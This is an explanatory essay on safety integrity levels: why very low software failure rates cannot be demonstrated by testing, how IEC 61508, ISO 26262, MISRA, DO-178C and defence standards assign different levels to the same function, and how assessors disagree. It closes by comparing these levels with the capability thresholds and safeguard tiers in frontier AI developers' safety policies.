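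If the system fails during the test and the engineers don't change it, showing SIL 1 will take about 76 years in total instead of 53. If they fix the fault, they have a new program, and the fix may have introduced another. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to become confident in the fix except by running the new version for a long time without a failure.

### Attempts to shorten the test

The best-known case against measuring very low failure rates is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli. It considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour, which is stricter than anything in the SIL tables. One copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would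 take about 114 years on average.

A single failure would also be poor evidence. The testers would have to wait for three failures to distinguish this system from one ten times worse, with a 5% risk of rejecting the good system and a 1% risk of accepting the bad one. That would take 342 years, even with 10,000 copies.

Extrapolating from test results can also require impractically long testing. Developers usually fix faults as testing reveals them, so the failure rate falls. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this decline to predict the current rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One program's chance of failing on an input was 98% after its first bug was removed and under 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd would take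 about 340,000 years because it would so rarely cause a failure. For the six programs in the experiment, the estimated time to find the last necessary bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to be found and fixed first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini also cite a study of some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

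Speeding up the test works for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing to their target would take if each test input took a tenth of a second. It would take 16 days for a system that receives one input a month in real use, 1.3 years for one input a day, and about 32 years for one an hour. But a flight control system handles at least ten inputs a second, and nobody can reduce that rate. Butler and Finelli also expected systems with less frequent inputs to need more computing time per input, which would cancel much of the gain.

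Computers have become much faster since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very extensive testing. They argue that the main doubts are then about the software that supplies the simulated inputs and the test oracle, which decides whether each output is right. If there is a 1% chance that the people who wrote the oracle misread the specification in the same way as the programmers, no amount of simulated testing will reduce the doubt about the system below 1%.

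They also object to others citing their 1993 paper as if it had set a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. They say the limit depends on the system, the evidence people can collect about it, and what people already know about similar systems.

### Starting from prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. For example, they may know that the team has a good record or that the program is simple. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to study how much this prior knowledge could help. In Bayesian statistics, a probability represents a person's degree of belief, which changes with evidence.

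They started with an observer who has no useful prior knowledge, and modelled this by treating all failure rates as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will run for another t hours without one is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

The observer should therefore give even odds that the system will run without failure for as long again as it already has. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, but the chance of another million is only about 0.1%. To give even odds on a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to see the system run for a billion hours without failure.

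Littlewood and Strigini admit that this total ignorance is unrealistic, so they also work backwards from the confidence an observer wants to have after the test. Suppose the system runs for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, without failing, and the observer then wants to give it a 50% chance of surviving another million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must have put that chance at 46% before the test. The test raises it by only four percentage points, so nearly all the observer's confidence has to come from something other than the test.

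Evidence for a failure rate could come from the development method's record. If a method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds on the next one is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product misses its target. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this estimate optimistic, because it assumes that the new project is like the old ones, and no accepted measure of similarity exists. An earlier project also counts as a success only if its product achieved the very low failure rate in question, and somebody would have had to observe the product for a very long time to establish that.

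A mathematical proof that the program meets its specification would be stronger evidence, but people and proof tools make mistakes, and a proof applies to a formal description of the world that may leave something out. Proof tools have improved greatly since 1993, which has reduced the risk of mistakes more than the risk of omissions. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a good record followed by a long test without failures justifies more confidence than either alone, but the gain is far too small to establish the failure rates they were considering.

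### Redundant versions

Redundancy works well against random hardware failures. Software developers can try something similar by having separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification. The versions then vote on each output.

Butler and Finelli show why this is attractive. If three versions run once a second and each fails with probability p = 10⁻⁶ per execution, each version alone would fail about every 12 days. The vote goes wrong only if at least two fail on the same execution, which has a probability of about 3p² if the failures are independent. This gives about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, the edge of the SIL 4 band. Without independence, however, the system's chance of failing in any hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

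Programmers on separate teams can make the same mistake, so their programs won't necessarily fail independently. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so versions can fail together even if their teams made different mistakes. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is hard, each version has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input, and none ever fails on an easy one. Each version then fails on 1 input in 10,000. If the failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 1 input in 100 million. Instead, both fail on 1 in 100,000, a thousand times as often, because all their failures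 fall among the same hard inputs.

An experiment can disprove that software versions fail independently, but can't confirm it at the failure rates that matter. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together once in several billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. The testers would conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of hundreds.

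Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that using several versions can still be expected to make a system somewhat more reliable than using one. Daniels and Tudor cite Hatton's analysis of the Knight and Leveson data, in which three voting versions failed 5 to 9 times less often than a single version. If versions with the same average failure rate had failed independently, three of them would have failed nearly 500 times less often.

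A later design avoids part of the problem by pairing a complex program with a second one simple enough that it may well contain no faults. If the simple program is faultless, it handles every input correctly, so it doesn't matter which inputs the complex one fails on. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that the two probabilities can therefore be multiplied. If the complex program fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and the engineers can justify an estimate of 1 in 100 for the chance that the simple one contains any fault, the pair should fail on no more than about 1 demand in 100,000.

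### The argument over software statistics

Everyone in this debate accepts that testing can't show extremely low failure rates in advance, but they disagree about whether software should have a failure rate at all. In a mailing-list exchange, Tudor (2015) objected that software isn't random and so has no "reliability", and that pretending otherwise makes safety work needlessly expensive. Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, agreed that the randomness lies in the environment, and saw this as consistent with his own view that the uncertainty comes mainly from how software interacts with the world outside it.

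Daniels and Tudor developed the objection in 2022. They criticized the Bernoulli process, a model in which every execution has the same chance of success, like repeated tosses of one coin. They describe a program that works perfectly 65,535 times and then fails because its counter goes back to zero. They also describe a program that can't handle 29 February. Someone who started it on 1 March 2016 would have seen 35,040 hours without a failure by 28 February 2020. Daniels and Tudor say this person would have been highly confident that the program was correct, but it would have failed the next day.

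Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that these examples don't meet the model's conditions. Engineers have to define a trial with a known starting state, and resetting the memory before each trial removes the counter problem. In the leap-year example, the date is an input, so a test on past dates doesn't cover the future operational profile. He agreed with Daniels and Tudor that nobody should look up the number of hours in the standard's annex and assume it applies to their software.

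The test-time formula also supports a much weaker claim than Daniels and Tudor suggest. At 99% confidence, four years (35,040 hours) without a failure rule out only rates above about one failure in 7,600 hours. A program that fails every leap day fails about once in 35,000 hours, so the claim would still be true. The danger comes from pooling hours across copies. A company that ran 100 copies over the same four years would count 3.5 million hours and claim less than one failure in about 760,000 hours, yet all 100 copies would fail on the same leap day. Daniels and Tudor were right to question whether a million copies running for an hour are equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. Ladkin considers the two essentially the same, which is reasonable for separate trials that each start from a reset, but not when all the copies run through the same dates.

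A second reply, *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022), calls failing to sample the relevant dates a textbook mistake and points to existing methods for software that keeps information between executions. Its best counterexample is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The station's main software-based protection system was allowed to fail on up to 1 in 1,000 demands because other protections, including a separate hard-wired system, backed it up. Statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the system met this limit. Showing this at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 realistic demands without a failure.

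Giving up on statistics would also have a drawback. Ladkin describes a company whose sensors have gone decades without a software-related failure. The company's developers wrote the software before the current edition of IEC 61508 existed, so on his reading the standard requires the company to rewrite it before using the sensors in a new safety-critical application. The new software would have hardly any operating record, but without statistics the company has no good way to argue for keeping the old software.

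In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) had already taken a middle position, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The Sizewell B result fits this view well.

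Daniels and Tudor propose relying instead on formal methods and on the record of DO-178B and its successor, DO-178C. They report that in nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service had been destroyed because software developed to DO-178B failed to implement its requirements correctly. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is itself a statistical argument, though a loose one. To complete it, someone would have to show that most of these systems achieved the required failure rate, and that they did so because their developers followed the standard.

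The record also leaves out faulty requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software did what its requirements specified, and those requirements let it push the aircraft's nose fully down when a single sensor failed. Daniels and Tudor discuss these accidents and call requirements the weak link. But IEC 61508 counts a mistake in the specification as a cause of systematic failure, so a record that excludes such mistakes can't show that a system achieved the failure rate of its SIL.

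### Evidence from equipment in service

Failure rates that nobody could demonstrate before a system entered service may become visible after thousands of copies have run for decades, and aircraft provide some evidence of this. Shooman's *Avionics software problem occurrence rates* (1996) analysed databases from the US Federal Aviation Administration and, according to Short's *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, found signs of failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour in software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe. Another message in the 2015 mailing-list thread, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, infers from Boeing's accident statistics that critical computers on aircraft such as the Airbus A320 had demonstrated a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour over hundreds of millions of hours. If these estimates are right, some developers have achieved rates in the SIL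 3 band or close to SIL 4.

In 2019 Short, a retired railway engineer, tried to find out whether SIL 4 signalling equipment achieves the failure rate attached to that level. He used manufacturers' data sheets and industry statistics to estimate how many hours such equipment had run. Train-borne units of the European signalling system contributed about 300 million hours, after he cut the raw figure by two-thirds because trains don't run all day and some units were only under contract. Four types of interlocking, which stop signallers from setting conflicting routes, contributed another 410 million. Some of these interlockings were older than the standards, but Short argues that their designers already did most of what the standards later set out.

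He knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of this equipment in about 710 million hours. The absence of accidents so far doesn't mean the rate is zero, so he assumed one accident, which gives a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

However, a SIL limits dangerous failures, most of which don't cause an accident. For example, a signal may wrongly show green when no train is near. Railways rarely publish data on such failures, so Short estimated their number from a similar event, trains passing a red signal. In Britain between 1992 and 2001, there were just over 200 potentially dangerous cases a year and four accidents in total, or about 500 cases per accident. Allowing for differences between railways, he assumed 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures per accident. After rounding the accident rate to 10⁻⁹ per hour, he got between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band even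 though the equipment was sold as SIL 4.

The result is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that the equipment is only as good as SIL 2. The bound is high largely because Short could count only part of the equipment and had to assume an accident that never happened. With more accident-free hours, the same calculation would give a lower rate. He guessed at a fuller count by doubling the interlocking hours and adding 25 remote control units and 25 axle counters (devices that detect trains) for every interlocking. With 500 unsafe failures per accident, this gave about 10⁻⁸ per hour, the edge of SIL 4. Short calls this a conjecture that needs more data.

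His bound is also less cautious than it looks, because assuming one accident where none has occurred corresponds to only about 63% confidence in the test-time formula. At 99% confidence, the accident rate would be 4.6 times higher, and the range for unsafe failures would extend into the SIL 1 band. He also pooled several products, so even a good result would describe their average, and one of the designs could still be unreliable.

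Better failure records would help more than additional running hours. If complete records showed no unsafe failures in those 710 million hours, the formula would give an average rate below 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour at 99% confidence, which is within the SIL 4 band. But complete records might show some, because Short knows first-hand of two or three unsafe failures in signalling, one of them during testing before the equipment entered service. He expects that suppliers and railway operators already collect the relevant data but have valid reasons for not publishing it.

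## Why can the same function receive different levels?

Short counted signalling equipment from a single industry, where "SIL 4" means much the same thing on every data sheet. Other industries use similar labels but derive them differently. Redmill compared three standards from the 1990s and found that each used a different basis for the level, so "SIL 3" is easy to misunderstand without the name of the standard.

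IEC 61508 starts from the required risk reduction, as in the reactor example. A function that guards against a serious accident can therefore receive a low level if other protections already make the accident rare.

The 1994 vehicle software guidelines from the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA) instead base the level on how well the occupants could still control the car after a failure, in the worst case. MISRA had developers predict this more immediate effect because whether a failure kills anyone depends on the traffic, the road and luck. A failure that makes the car uncontrollable gets level 4, one that makes it "difficult to control" gets level 3, and one that is only a nuisance gets level 0. The guidelines describe acceptable failure rates only in words, from "reasonably possible" at level 0 to "extremely improbable" at level 4, because MISRA knew that nobody could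 measure very low rates for software.

The 1996 edition of the UK's Defence Standard 00-56 based a function's level on the severity of the accident it was meant to prevent. The first or only function preventing an accident needed SIL 4 if the accident was catastrophic, and SIL 3 if it was critical, which is one step less severe. The level of any further function also depended on how likely the first was to fail, so the backup to a reliable function could have a lower level. Even for a SIL 4 function, designers could claim nothing better than a "remote" chance of failure. To make a catastrophic accident "improbable", they needed a second function, however good they believed the first to be.

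Car makers now use ISO 26262, whose Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) run from A, the lowest, to D. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, reproduce the table that assigns them. Analysts give each hazardous event three ratings:

- Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones).
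- Exposure runs from E1 (most drivers meet the situation less than once a year) to E4 (it happens on almost every drive).
- Controllability is C1 if at least 99% of people could avoid harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could.

Adding the three numbers reproduces the table. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is "QM", which requires only ordinary quality management. Above QM, a disagreement of one class on one rating is therefore enough to change the level.

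DO-178C contains the development rules for aircraft software at levels A (the strictest) to E, but engineers assign the level using a separate guideline, ARP 4754. *Similarities and dissimilarities between safety levels and security levels* (Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues, 2012) explains that engineers place the effects of a failure in one of five classes, from catastrophic to "no safety effect", and each class corresponds to one level. They can then adjust the level if the design has independent backups.

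### One brake under five schemes

Suppose a car has electronic brakes. The dangerous failure is that the driver presses the pedal and nothing happens. The following figures are invented:

- The worst resulting crash would kill several people.
- Drivers need to brake in traffic on almost every trip.
- The public will tolerate one fatal crash from this cause in 200 million hours of driving, or 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.
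- Car 1 has no other useful brake. One failure in 10 kills someone, fewer than 90% of drivers avoid harm, and in the worst case the car is uncontrollable.
- Car 2 also has a separate emergency brake that the driver works by hand. One failure in 100 kills someone, 95% of drivers avoid harm, and in the worst case the car is difficult to control.
- The pedal brake is the first function under Defence Standard 00-56, and the emergency brake is the second.

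| Scheme | What determines the level here | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Tolerable crash rate divided by the chance that a failure kills | SIL 3 (5 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour) | SIL 2 (5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour) |
| MISRA, 1994 | Worst effect on control of the car | 4 | 3 |
| Defence Standard 00-56, 1996 | Severity of the accident | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |
| ISO 26262 | S3 and E4, with C3 for car 1 and C2 for car 2 | ASIL D | ASIL C |
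| ARP 4754 and DO-178C, if they applied to cars | Severity of the failure's effects | A | A, or lower if engineers can justify the backup's independence |

The pedal brake in car 2 is SIL 2 under IEC 61508 and SIL 4 under the defence standard. The IEC calculation lowers the pedal brake's level to account for the deaths that the emergency brake prevents. The defence standard instead allows the emergency brake a lower level because the pedal brake is so reliable.

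The IEC result also depends on how many crashes the public tolerates, a number the other schemes don't use explicitly. If the public tolerated ten times as many, both IEC levels would drop by one and the rest of the table would stay the same.

The ISO 26262 results are consistent with work on real designs. In a dissertation on fully electromechanical brakes, Schrade concludes that such a system must guarantee at least low decelerations at ASIL D. The requirements are much lower for cars that have these brakes only on the rear axle and hydraulic brakes on the front.

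A real braking system also has several functions, and each can need its own level. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) identified eight safety goals for ordinary brakes with antilock and stability control. Unintended braking, for example, is a different hazard from having no brakes.

The ASIL and SIL schemes each have their own development rules, so ASIL D is not another name for SIL 4. In an ISO 26262 table that Khastgir and colleagues reproduce, fault injection, in which testers deliberately introduce faults, is "highly recommended" for ASIL D and "recommended" for ASIL C.

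Sometimes a different SIL doesn't change how the software must be developed. Short points out that EN 50128, a railway software standard, has the same software measures for SIL 1 and SIL 2, and the same measures for SIL 3 and SIL 4. A railway programmer would therefore do the same work for a SIL 3 brake as for a SIL 4 one, although SIL 4 permits only a tenth as many dangerous failures. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that stricter methods achieve each level's failure rate.

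### Which differences are justified?

The level changes along each row of the brake table because the car changes. A car with a good emergency brake depends less on its pedal brake, so a lower level is reasonable. The car is the same down each column, and the differences come from the schemes.

Many differences between industries are like those along the rows. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly's *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* contrasts the Boeing 777 with the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The 777's flight computers are the only means of controlling the aircraft's pitch, roll and yaw, so they needed the highest level of assurance. Sizewell B's protection software needed less assurance because it had a hard-wired backup.

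Industries also differ in how much time people have to intervene. Fearnley's *Where are your SIL assessments now?* cites HSE guidance that plant operators should have at least 20 minutes to respond to an alarm for their response to count as a separate layer of protection. A driver whose brakes fail has only seconds, so it makes sense for car makers to rate what an ordinary driver could do in that time, and for plant engineers to ask whether the operator would have time to act at all.

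Blanquart and colleagues argue that even the choice between severity and probability may be only a matter of presentation. If people agree on a maximum acceptable probability for each severity of accident, engineers can convert one into the other. This is a good reply to the complaint that one standard has a column for severity and another has one for failure rates. As they acknowledge, it works only if that limit is well defined. It also doesn't settle how much credit to give for backups. They note that European space standards don't explicitly describe how to account for a design's backups, so engineers have to justify this case by case. The gap between SIL 2 and SIL 4 for car 2 comes from this kind of choice.

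### Three methods for one standard

Engineers following the same standard, whether IEC 61508 or its process-industry counterpart, IEC 61511, can derive a level in several ways. A risk matrix is a grid of severity against likelihood. A risk graph is a decision tree with questions such as how bad the injury would be, how often anyone is nearby, and how often the dangerous event would occur. Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) uses the same arithmetic as the reactor example, with a failure probability for each independent protection.

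Fearnley, a consultant who runs such assessments, reports that many companies began with risk matrices, which are no longer considered best practice. In checks for clients, risk graphs and LOPA gave essentially the same level if the company had calibrated both consistently. But risk graphs offer only a few options for each question. The usual options for the chance that someone is close enough to be hurt are 1 and 0.1, whereas 0.01 may be right for a long pipeline through empty land.

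In a hypothetical example, engineers assign different levels to a pipeline's shutdown function only because they round the chance that someone is nearby differently. Without the function, the pipeline would burst once in ten years, killing anyone nearby, and the company tolerates one death in 50,000 years. If the engineers use a chance of 0.01, a death would occur once in 1,000 years without the function, so it may fail on 1 demand in 50, which is SIL 1. If they use the risk graph's figure of 0.1, a death would occur once in 100 years, so the function may fail on only 1 demand in 500, which is SIL 2.

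*Risk Graphs and LOPA Viewed through a Lens of Application* describes a larger comparison, in which analysts rated nearly 100 hazard scenarios with both methods. They calibrated the methods to the same criteria but warned that the results may still disagree. Risk graphs remain popular because they are quick. *On the use of LOPA and risk graphs for SIL determination* (2014) describes them as convenient for screening large numbers of functions before a LOPA, though many companies use them on their own.

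Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) was partly a response to arbitrary levels. According to Process Improvement Institute's *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026), some of its originators needed it in the 1990s to argue against adding safety functions to systems that already had adequate protection. The method still relies on people to judge correctly how severe an accident would be.

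It also relies on them to count the protections correctly, and a miscount can easily change the level. If a protection fails 1 time in 10, counting it lowers the required level by about one. Fearnley has seen early assessments that counted an alarm, the operator's response to it and an automatic action as three protections, although all three depended on the same instrument. Another team wanted to count operators pressing a compressor's emergency stop when an alarm sounded. When Fearnley had the team ring the control room, the operators said they would send someone to look at the machine and then wait for the automatic trips, because restarting the plant took 24 hours.

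### Different teams, different levels

In 2005, a petrol tank overfilled at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, and an explosion followed. HSE received many LOPA studies afterwards. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of them, all about overfilled tanks. Eleven recommended SIL 2, one SIL 1, and three no SIL.

The numbers behind this apparent fairly good agreement varied widely. For example, the assumed chance that the spilled fuel would ignite ranged from 3% to 90%, a factor of 30, which is enough to move a result by more than one level. Some of this variation was legitimate because the sites and liquids differed, but the reviewers also found unsuitable data, double counting of low staffing levels, and protections that shared equipment. Only one of the 15 studies tested how much its conclusion depended on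 an assumption.

The review also lists how far each site's predicted accident rate exceeded the company's target, which implies a maximum failure probability for any added protection. Of the 11 studies that recommended SIL 2, only two had a probability in the SIL 2 band. By this measure, SIL 1 or less would have been enough in eight of the others, and one needed SIL 3. Some studies proposed replacing an existing alarm, so the new system would have to reduce risk by more than this figure implies, and some companies may have rounded up to be safe. Chambers and colleagues approved of the cautious recommendations, given the problems with the analyses. Still, many of these companies probably didn't derive SIL 2 from their calculations.

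Because those studies covered different sites, they can't show how much of the variation came from the assessors. Khastgir and colleagues tested this more directly by having 12 specialists in three groups rate the same two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel or pedals. In one event the pod drove into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it braked when it shouldn't have. They reshuffled the groups after the first and third rounds. Before the third round, they gave the specialists rules for rating severity and controllability from facts such as speed and distance.

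| Round | Rules provided? | Pod drives into someone | Pod brakes unintentionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels, up to two apart | Three different levels, up to two apart |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

In the second round, two groups rated the collision ASIL C and the third rated it QM, three levels lower. ISO 26262 sets many strict development requirements for ASIL C and none for QM.

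Even the agreement in the last round was partly luck. Two groups had rated the severity of unintended braking as S1 and the third as S2, so differences in their other ratings must have offset the difference in severity. The researchers had not written rules for rating exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but the groups disagreed about exposure too.

The experiment was small. The groups had only 25 minutes per round and limited information, and they filled the gaps with different assumptions. Controllability is also hard to apply to a vehicle that nobody on board can drive. A full assessment with more detail would probably produce less variation. But the participants were experienced, and eight of the 12 had taken part in the international committee discussions on ISO 26262.

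Better rules might make teams agree without making their answers right. The researchers told participants not to question the rules' validity, and some of the rules look odd. For example, with strong brakes and an obstacle less than 6 metres and one second away, a pod moving at under 11 km/h counts as harder to control than one moving at 11 to 16 km/h. Khastgir and colleagues also mention an incentive that no rule removes. Higher levels cost more, so the car industry is under constant pressure to arrive at lower ones.

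Machinery assessments show similar variation. *Risk estimation studies in the context of a machine control function* (Hietikko, Malm and Alanen, 2011) had different groups estimate the risk for the same control function, and their results differed. But when assessors in *Comparing the process from risks to SIL/PL assignment* (Malm, 2016) derived requirements under two machinery standards, the results matched in most cases, with some exceptions at low risks. So separate standards with similar methods can agree quite well, even if different groups assessing the same function sometimes don't.

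### Levels without their context

Once a team has chosen a level, other people tend to use the number without the analysis behind it. Redmill objects to phrases such as "This is a SIL 3 pump". Whether a pump's failure is dangerous depends on its use. Stopping is dangerous if the pump cools a reactor, but it is the safe outcome if the pump is filling a tank that is about to overflow. The pump's maker can't know which failures to count as dangerous, and a buyer who counts them all will pay for reliability that safety doesn't require.

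Redmill would rather have suppliers describe how rigorously they developed the component, who assessed it, how it performed in tests, and where it has been used. The buyer would still have to assess the new system as a whole.

Reuse causes the same trouble even when the old and new applications both need SIL 2. A small difference in design or use can matter a great deal, and the two applications may need different qualities. A SIL is about reliability, but an emergency communications link can tolerate frequent failures if each lasts only a second, so its availability matters more. Even a rare failure can be serious if it lasts long enough. Redmill also describes an air traffic control system that crashed during routine testing after a momentary loss of power. It took about an hour to restart and recalibrate, and in the meantime controllers had no radar and could reach pilots only through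 an antiquated radio system.

People also add levels together. In a discussion of IEC 61508, someone told Redmill that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3". The idea came from Defence Standard 00-56, which let designers build a SIL 4 function from two independent SIL 3 components, but only under strict rules and with a SIL 4 device to combine them. IEC 61508 had no such rule when Redmill was writing in 2000, but its 2010 edition lets designers claim one more grade of systematic capability for a pair of elements if they can show that the two are sufficiently independent.

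The level a pair of safety systems receives can depend on whether their failures are independent. Suppose two shutdown systems each fail on 1 demand in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000, which is better than SIL 3 requires. If a fifth of each system's failures have a cause that disables both, the pair fails on about 1 demand in 500, which meets only SIL 2.

An assigned level can also become outdated. Fearnley has visited plants where the assessment assumed that hardly anyone would enter a dangerous area, but the fence had never been built or staff were storing spare equipment there. If the chance of someone being nearby is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the function needs a higher level than the one on file. Fearnley knows few companies that routinely check for this.

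Finally, a safety system can create hazards of its own, and Redmill complains that most advice on SILs ignores them. For example, a fire system that releases a smothering gas has to work when there is a fire, but it also has to avoid releasing the gas into a room full of people when there isn't one. A level assigned for putting out fires doesn't cover accidental release.

Hawkins and colleagues describe an accident in which a safety feature kept an aircraft from braking. The Airbus A320's software prevented pilots from using the spoilers and reverse thrust in the air, where using them could be catastrophic. It allowed reverse thrust only when each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons. It allowed the spoilers only under that same condition or when the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. In September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, banked to one side because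 the crew expected a crosswind. Only one side's landing gear carried weight, and its wheels slid on the water without turning fast enough. The software therefore treated the aircraft as airborne, and the pilots could not override it. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, killing two of the 70 people on board. The software had worked as specified, so building it to a higher level would not have helped unless the extra checks had led someone to question the specification.

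## What does a frontier AI tier describe?

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, also use graded labels to decide how much protection a product needs. They usually start by asking what harm the model could do without protection, whereas a plant engineer starts with a shutdown function and asks how dependable it must be. If the model's abilities are dangerous enough, the developer has to add safeguards.

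A capability threshold describes a level of ability that counts as dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of being able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies and puts capability thresholds first among the elements those policies share. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first to adopt such a policy.

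### How a threshold triggers safeguards

Under an older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one they had tested thoroughly. One sign of this was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements also prompted a full set of tests.

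If staff could show from the tests that the model was far enough below every threshold, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. Otherwise, staff had to treat the model as having crossed a threshold, raise the safeguards to the next standard, and check that the model didn't need an even higher one. Anthropic could therefore have to strengthen its safeguards before anyone had shown that the model was dangerous.

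For the weapons threshold, the next standard had two parts. Deployment safeguards, such as filters that detect dangerous requests, had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Security safeguards had to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on other computers, without the developer's filters.

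Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for novel types. The third covers AI systems that could sabotage important work, and the fourth covers AI that automates research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Most recommendations describe an argument a developer should be able to make, followed by the measures the developer will probably need. For known weapons, the developer should be able to argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model.

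OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, while a Critical capability creates a new kind of route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model with a High capability, and also while it develops a model with a Critical one.

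Staff describe the model's abilities in a Capabilities Report. If the model crosses a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well each protection works, and how much risk remains. An internal advisory group reviews both reports, and the company's leaders make the decision.

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, and then the minimum abilities it would need to do so. They also set an earlier "alert threshold" so that they can prepare before a model reaches the critical level. The April 2026 version adds Tracked Capability Levels for abilities that could cause significant but less than severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes applying some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold.

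### The biosafety origin

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in September 2023. It modelled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which govern laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. ASLs resemble SILs but do not derive from them; SILs came from British guidance on computer-based control systems. Engineers' criticisms of SILs apply to ASLs only where the two schemes work the same way.

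Biosafety levels are also a useful comparison. A level from 1 to 4 describes a laboratory's practices, equipment and building. Microbes have a separate classification, called a risk group, based mainly on how serious a disease they cause and whether anyone can treat or prevent it. The two numbers often match, but they can differ because the precautions depend on the work as well as the microbe. HIV is in Risk Group 3, yet American laboratories can handle ordinary patient samples at biosafety level 2, and need level 3 when they grow large or concentrated quantities of the virus.

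Anthropic's 2023 scheme used the same number for how dangerous a model was and for the protections it needed. An ASL-2 model showed early signs of dangerous abilities, and an ASL-3 model substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously to a limited degree. Because the protections had the same names, "ASL-3" could describe a dangerous model or a well-protected one. Bishop had made a similar complaint about SILs.

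### What the labels have meant

In October 2024 Anthropic removed models from the definition of an ASL, so that the term referred only to a group of safeguards. It defined the dangerous abilities separately, as named capability thresholds. Anthropic said this let it match safeguards to particular abilities instead of broad categories of model. For example, a model might need stronger protection against theft but no new filters for its users.

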